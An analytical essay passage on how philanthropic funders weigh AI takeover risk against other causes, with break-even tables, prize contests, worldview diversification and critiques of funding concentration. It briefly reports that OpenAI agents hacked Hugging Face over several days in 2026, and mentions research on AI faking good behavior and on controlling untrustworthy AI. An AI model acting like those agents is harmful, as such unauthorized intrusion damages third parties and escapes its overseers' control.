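Some projects that do good on one view would do harm on another, rather than just waste money. Slowing AI is the clearest example, and it is currently being proposed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing frontier AI, with a five-part plan for legislation.

This rough calculation counts only people alive today. It assumes that a one-year delay would remove a tenth of the takeover risk, that a takeover would kill all 8.2 billion people, and that a million people would die because the delay would make new medicines arrive later.

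| Takeover risk | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 million | 1 million | 81 million saved |
| 0.12% | 1 million | 1 million | About zero |
| 0.01% | 82,000 | 1 million | 918,000 lost |

The break-even risk of 0.12% matches the skeptics' median estimate after eight weeks of debate in a 2023 study, though the study defined catastrophe more broadly than everyone dying. For someone who thinks delayed medicines would cause 10 million deaths, the break-even takeover risk would be about 1.2%.

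The assumption that a delay would reduce the risk is the weakest part. If careful companies slowed down and a reckless competitor took the lead, the risk might instead rise by a tenth. At a takeover risk of 10%, that would mean 82 million more expected deaths, so a badly designed slowdown should worry the takeover funder more than anyone. The normal-technology funder also objects that controls strict enough to enforce a long delay would concentrate power over AI in a few companies and governments.

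Narayanan and Kapoor think that publishing models for anyone to download promotes competition and gives defenders better tools, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Even technical safety research can help on one view of AI risk and do harm on another. The amplifier funder might welcome research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, but Narayanan and Kapoor class this with restriction, and it could leave defenders with weaker tools. They also point out that alignment has helped companies sell AI. A grant for alignment research may therefore speed up the technology that the takeover funder fears.

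Donors on opposite sides can easily waste each other's money. If one spends $10 million campaigning for an AI pause and another spends $10 million campaigning against it, they may largely cancel each other out. They would do better to put the $20 million into something they both value, such as cleaner air, provided each can trust the other to keep the agreement.

A compromise between the two positions may be worse than either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers can't just combine restricting AI with spreading it widely, because each policy undermines the other. Funders can look for narrower rules instead. Narayanan thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight, is a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue it until they can do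 so safely. A grant to study how inspectors could detect such a loop would therefore be useful to a funder worried about AI takeover, and a funder who sees AI as a normal technology would have little reason to oppose it.

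## How funders have acted on their views of AI risk

Two large funders have offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI. Most other funders have shown their views on AI risk only through their grants.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened its contest in September 2022. AI was one of its top priorities, but Beckstead, who ran the fund, wrote that this choice depended on hard judgments that too few outsiders had examined. The team strongly suspected that it was wrong in at least one of three ways. AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem.

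Beckstead put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Assuming people developed AGI by 2070, Beckstead estimated a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this 15% estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

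The 15% applies only if AGI arrives, so the overall risk is lower. The table uses an assumed 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which is between Beckstead's two forecasts.

| Risk if AGI arrives by 2070 | Overall risk | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | $1.5 million |
| 35% | 14% | $500,000 |
| 15% (Beckstead's estimate) | 6% | None |
| 7% | 2.8% | $500,000 |
| 3% | 1.2% | $1.5 million |

For the invented pair of $100 million grants, one for AI and one for pandemics, the break-even AI risk was 2%. If an essay moved Beckstead's estimate of AI risk to 7%, the AI grant would still be better. If it moved his estimate to 3%, the pandemic grant would be about 1.7 times as good, and redirecting $100 million to a much better project would easily justify a $1.5 million prize.

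Entrants had reason to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have an outside company choose a panel of superforecasters to review some entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant should have won one of the largest prizes but hadn't, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead no longer expected anyone to pay the prizes.

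Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started a smaller contest the following March. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 and on the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in total and accepted work begun for the Future Fund.

The contest drew 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). At least four of the six winners each argued against a common reason for alarm. One first-prize winner argued that financial markets did not expect AGI, whether safe or dangerous, within 30 years. The other denied that human evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. A third winner estimated a less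 than 1% chance that AI systems would by default fake good behavior to hide their real goals. A fourth argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

The judges did not accept everything in these essays and were impressed by some entries' clear arguments for conclusions they rejected. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

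It is hard to tell whether these essays changed any grants. Schukraft did not announce a revised probability or a new budget. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI later rose steeply, and its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, although the essay on markets would suggest expecting it later. The skeptical essays may still have lowered Open Philanthropy's estimates of particular dangers.

The $300,000 in prizes was less than a thousandth of what Open Philanthropy had granted by 2023 to reduce extreme AI risks. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put that total at $330 million.

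### Worldview diversification

A funder can also protect itself against being wrong about AI by dividing its budget among several plausible sets of beliefs and values, instead of giving it all to the one it favors most. Coefficient Giving has used this approach, called worldview diversification, for years.

As an invented example, a funder with $100 million is evenly torn between counting all future generations and counting only people alive today.

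| Good done per $1 million | Counting future generations | Counting only people alive today | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grants | 1,000 | 2 | 501 |
| Bed nets | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the funder goes by the average, it should spend everything on AI. Under worldview diversification, it might instead allot $50 million to each view, so half the money would go to AI and half to bed nets. By the funder's own average, that split would do only about half as much good as spending everything on AI.

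This loss is acceptable because the average treats a unit of good on one view as equal to a unit on the other, and nobody knows how to make that conversion. The average favors the first view because of its large numbers, not its plausibility. Even if those numbers were ten times too high, the average would still favor spending everything on AI.

Under this method, a change of mind about AI affects only part of the budget. If new evidence cut the value of AI grants from 1,000 to 5, the first $50 million might go to preventing pandemics instead, but funding for bed nets would not change. The method's main weakness is that someone still has to choose each view's share, with no agreed way to do it.

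In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that staff have traditionally tried to move money between areas so that the last dollar in each does about the same amount of good. Some choices between worldviews are still zero-sum, but nearly every program has a larger budget in 2026, and Berger wants staff to spend less time on these trade-offs and more on helping to create new organizations.

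### Coefficient Giving's growth in AI

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI work, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of this money is spread over several years, so the recipients' annual spending will rise less sharply than the commitments. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three.

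Coefficient Giving gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, and the ratio looks only a little higher in 2026. That ratio would be right if returns were logarithmic, the two fields were equally tractable, and AI were five or six times as dangerous as pandemics. We can't infer Coefficient Giving's own estimate of the relative danger from this ratio alone, because its grants also depend on what other funders do and on which good proposals its staff have time to find. Staff time is the main limit on its growth.

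Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase: its staff think AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and they expect many new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

It has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Moving this fast makes sense if the danger is near, but it leaves less time to notice a bad grant.

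Coefficient Giving is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. It gave just over $1 billion in total in 2025, roughly a third of it to AI. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the funder is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, of which AI would be about half. Most of the new money is therefore going to AI.

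#### Berger's change of view

Berger worked on global health for most of his career at Coefficient Giving. In his letter he recalls being "initially skeptical" that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Every year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. He now thinks continued rapid progress is most likely, and acknowledges that people who expected AGI soon made better predictions than he did.

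He notes that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can also produce financial bubbles. This reasoning is mostly about speed, not about whether AI systems will seek power.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. Redwood was one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to analyze the hack. Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of work would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI "look quite prescient". The incident shows that the early money built expertise that people later needed, but it is much weaker evidence that the money has made an existential catastrophe less likely.

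A funder can also act on AI risk without thinking disaster is likely. Berger describes the original decision on AI as a bet on "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

Coefficient Giving has acted much like the unsure funder in the earlier comparison of projects. In late 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, a member of its AI governance staff wrote that they were very uncertain about how large AI risk was, which dangers mattered most and when they might arrive. For that reason, most of the money had gone to training people and basic research rather than advocacy for particular measures. Coefficient Giving still says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. One team now plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others spread their grants across faster and slower scenarios.

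Funders' plans can also change quickly. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time starting organizations that would need large sums later. A few months afterwards, the AI budget was on course to nearly triple.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities has built a mathematical model to divide money among causes. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds. These work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, the last through separate funds for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Rethink Priorities describes the calculation in roughly four steps:

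1. Researchers estimate how much good each fund does with its next dollar, and how quickly this falls as it gets more money.
2. They define several worldviews. Each has its own values for things like a year of human life or a year of a chicken's suffering, its own weights for effects at different times in the future, and its own attitude to risk. Researchers also give each worldview a credence, which is how likely they think it is to be right.
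3. The model scores every fund under every worldview.
4. Nine methods of combining the scores each divide an imaginary $200 million, in steps of $2 million, and the model takes a weighted average of the nine results.

One of the nine methods, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews like delegates who have to negotiate how to divide the money. This makes a view with enormous estimates of value less likely to get the whole budget, the way the first view did in the bed net example.

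Five of the 14 worldviews at launch, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away, on the view that nobody can tell what effects today's actions will have by then.

#### How the model treats AI

The original version reduced the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would destroy its benefits or make it pointless. Marcus Davis, the chief executive, said he chose 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or compare causes. He called the figure an approximation and wants to replace it with one based on a more systematic method, such as a formal survey.

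One reader of the Rethink Priorities announcement was skeptical about giving 46% of the money to animal welfare when AI might soon change everything. Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% makes little difference. AI safety doesn't get much more money, and catastrophic risks as a whole get less, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

This is surprising because raising the discount from 40% to 90% cuts the remaining value of other work from 60% to 10%, which makes AI safety six times as good by comparison. If that barely affects AI safety's share, the split must depend mostly on other things, such as how much animals matter and how willing a donor is to back long shots. A donor who dislikes long shots may refuse to fund AI safety even when everything else looks worse.

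The assumptions about catastrophic risk are also open to dispute. The model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis, which can multiply the value of reducing present risk many times. Laura Duffy, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the hypothesis may be wrong. The team used it partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field believe it. Rethink Priorities warns on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that the division among AI, nuclear and biosecurity funds is less certain than the rest, since it depends on how much existential risk each threat poses. The model therefore can't help a funder much in choosing between AI and pandemics.

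Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that handles AI better. Each fund has its own multiplier for how AI might affect its work, apart from the risk of extinction. The multiplier can be above 1, which matters because AI could make some work, including some pandemic projects, more valuable. The later version also uses six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine.

#### The first round and its critics

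Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. That is less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year, so its funding model matters more as an example than for the amount it distributes.

The $700,000 is far less than the $200 million that the model assumes. A donor with $200 million might fill the best fund's needs and move on to the next best, but a donor with $700,000 would hardly ever do so. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities asks donors to think of their gifts as part of one "megadonor". That is reasonable if other donors adjust their giving to match. Otherwise, diminishing returns are a weak reason to divide such a small sum so widely, though disagreement between worldviews could still justify it.

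Another reader worried that the researchers were biased, saying that half of them had strongly advocated animal welfare work in the past and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis answered that the people this reader had counted were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He added that he would not consider any organization unbiased on this question if it belonged to effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. His team had published its assumptions for that reason, and he asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

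Publishing these estimates has already helped a little. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* results, a reader questioned the estimate for campaigns to free hens from cages. Duffy found a typo in the top of the range, which should have been 29 hens per dollar, not 22. She also explained that the researchers had cut one estimate by 70%, a rough guess, to convert past average results into the value of the next dollar.

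Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, and the Cross-Cause Fund gives money to funds run by all three. Rethink Priorities discloses these financial ties and says that none of the three organizations influenced the choice of funds. The disclosure helps readers judge the result, but they can't tell from it what a team without those ties would have recommended.

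### Funders that made other choices

The Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrates much more on AI than Coefficient Giving does. In 2025 it gave most of its money to AI, about $30 million according to the figures in *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year. A small funder can specialize like this without leaving other causes short of money, provided that larger funders continue to support them.

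The ten foundations behind Humanity AI have made nearly the opposite choice. Together they have committed an average of $100 million a year. They treat AI as a serious social problem, but their stated priorities, such as jobs and democracy, are closer to those of a funder who sees AI as a normal technology than to those of one who fears an AI takeover.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the maker of ChatGPT, seems to fall in between. Berger told Smith that one of the foundation's major areas is AI resilience, which Coefficient Giving also supports. The foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Both areas could appeal to someone who expects people to stay in control of AI.

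The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, wound down its nuclear program in the early 2020s. It is now a member of Humanity AI, so it is not an example of a funder moving from nuclear war to AI takeover. Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) describes a new $10 million Nuclear Consortium, which Longview helped launch to revive philanthropy in the field. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to Tsimerman's institute alone. Even a funder who thinks AI is far more dangerous than nuclear war might now do more good by giving the next dollar to nuclear risk.

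### Do funders pay people to agree with them?

When one donor supplies much of a field's money, the donor's opinions can spread through the people it supports. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's grants let it express its strategic preferences through many channels, including training, conferences and new organizations. They cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture".

The AI safety training program MATS began as a student side project and received its first grant from Open Philanthropy, $250,000, in 2019. It now trains around 100 people at a time. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS graduates make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes, so a small early grant had a large effect. But if the program mostly attracts people who already share the funder's worries, experts the funder helped train may later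 repeat its own opinion back to it.

This matters because Coefficient Giving's first reason for spending more is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The evidence for faster progress doesn't come only from its grantees, since anyone can see what AI models do in mathematics or programming. Estimates of the likelihood of an AI takeover are much harder to check, so the danger of circular reasoning is greater with them.

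In 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's governance team responded to similar criticism by saying that the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic questions, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. By this account, its grantees often argued for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. The team member said the funder also advised more than 20 other donors and hoped that several more funders of similar size would enter the field.

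Critics in the same discussion pointed to Open Philanthropy's dependence on Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One critic estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, an estimate the staff member disputed. Good Ventures had said that it was not the right funder for some right-of-center work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy could recommend such projects to other donors, but they declined most of its recommendations. The staff member said that the shortage was of promising projects, not money.

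The field has become somewhat less dependent on one foundation since then. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million, about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed. Coefficient Giving's support for dissenters also shows that it doesn't insist on agreement. Outsiders can't see whether it turns down skeptical proposals more often than equally good proposals from people who share its views.

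Mistakes are also harder to notice in a field where funding is concentrated. Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can observe the catastrophes that AI safety grants prevented, whereas environmental donors can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Their example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Years later, critics still say it helped the company speed up AI progress and so increased the danger, while defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Several independent funders would be less likely to all make the same mistake, though they wouldn't settle such questions either.

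### AI wealth and AI safety

Funding for AI safety may soon come from the AI industry. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, about 20 times what Manifund's listed funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Much of it would go to other causes, but if a tenth went to AI safety, the field's annual funding could triple. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money.

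Donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies may prefer safety work that lets those companies keep growing, since a long pause in AI development would probably cost these donors a lot of money. Even if they never interfere with a grant, an organization that hopes for their support may avoid criticizing the companies or campaigning for strict limits. The large grants that Coefficient Giving has highlighted are for alignment research, methods of control and measurements of AI progress, all of which can continue while the companies expand.

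Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of the $7 billion it has given away so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, a staff member wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticized them too rarely. Organizations that Open Philanthropy supported also regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose.

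These replies are fairly convincing about the past, when little of the money came from AI company employees. They are less convincing about a future in which those employees are the main donors. The source of a donor's wealth doesn't affect how dangerous AI is, and refusing the money could leave useful research unfunded. But it does give funders with no stake in AI companies a reason to support the work that these employees are most likely to avoid funding, such as independent audits and advocacy for binding rules. Long grants would help too, since an organization with three years of funding can more easily risk displeasing a donor.

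People with AI shares also have to decide when to give. Rethink Priorities suggests that donors willing to take risks should consider saving a good part of their money, because AI may bring large investment returns and new opportunities. It makes an exception for donors concerned about AI safety, who it says should give more now. That seems right, because if AI advances quickly, these donors' AI shares may be worth the most when there is no longer time for research that takes five years.
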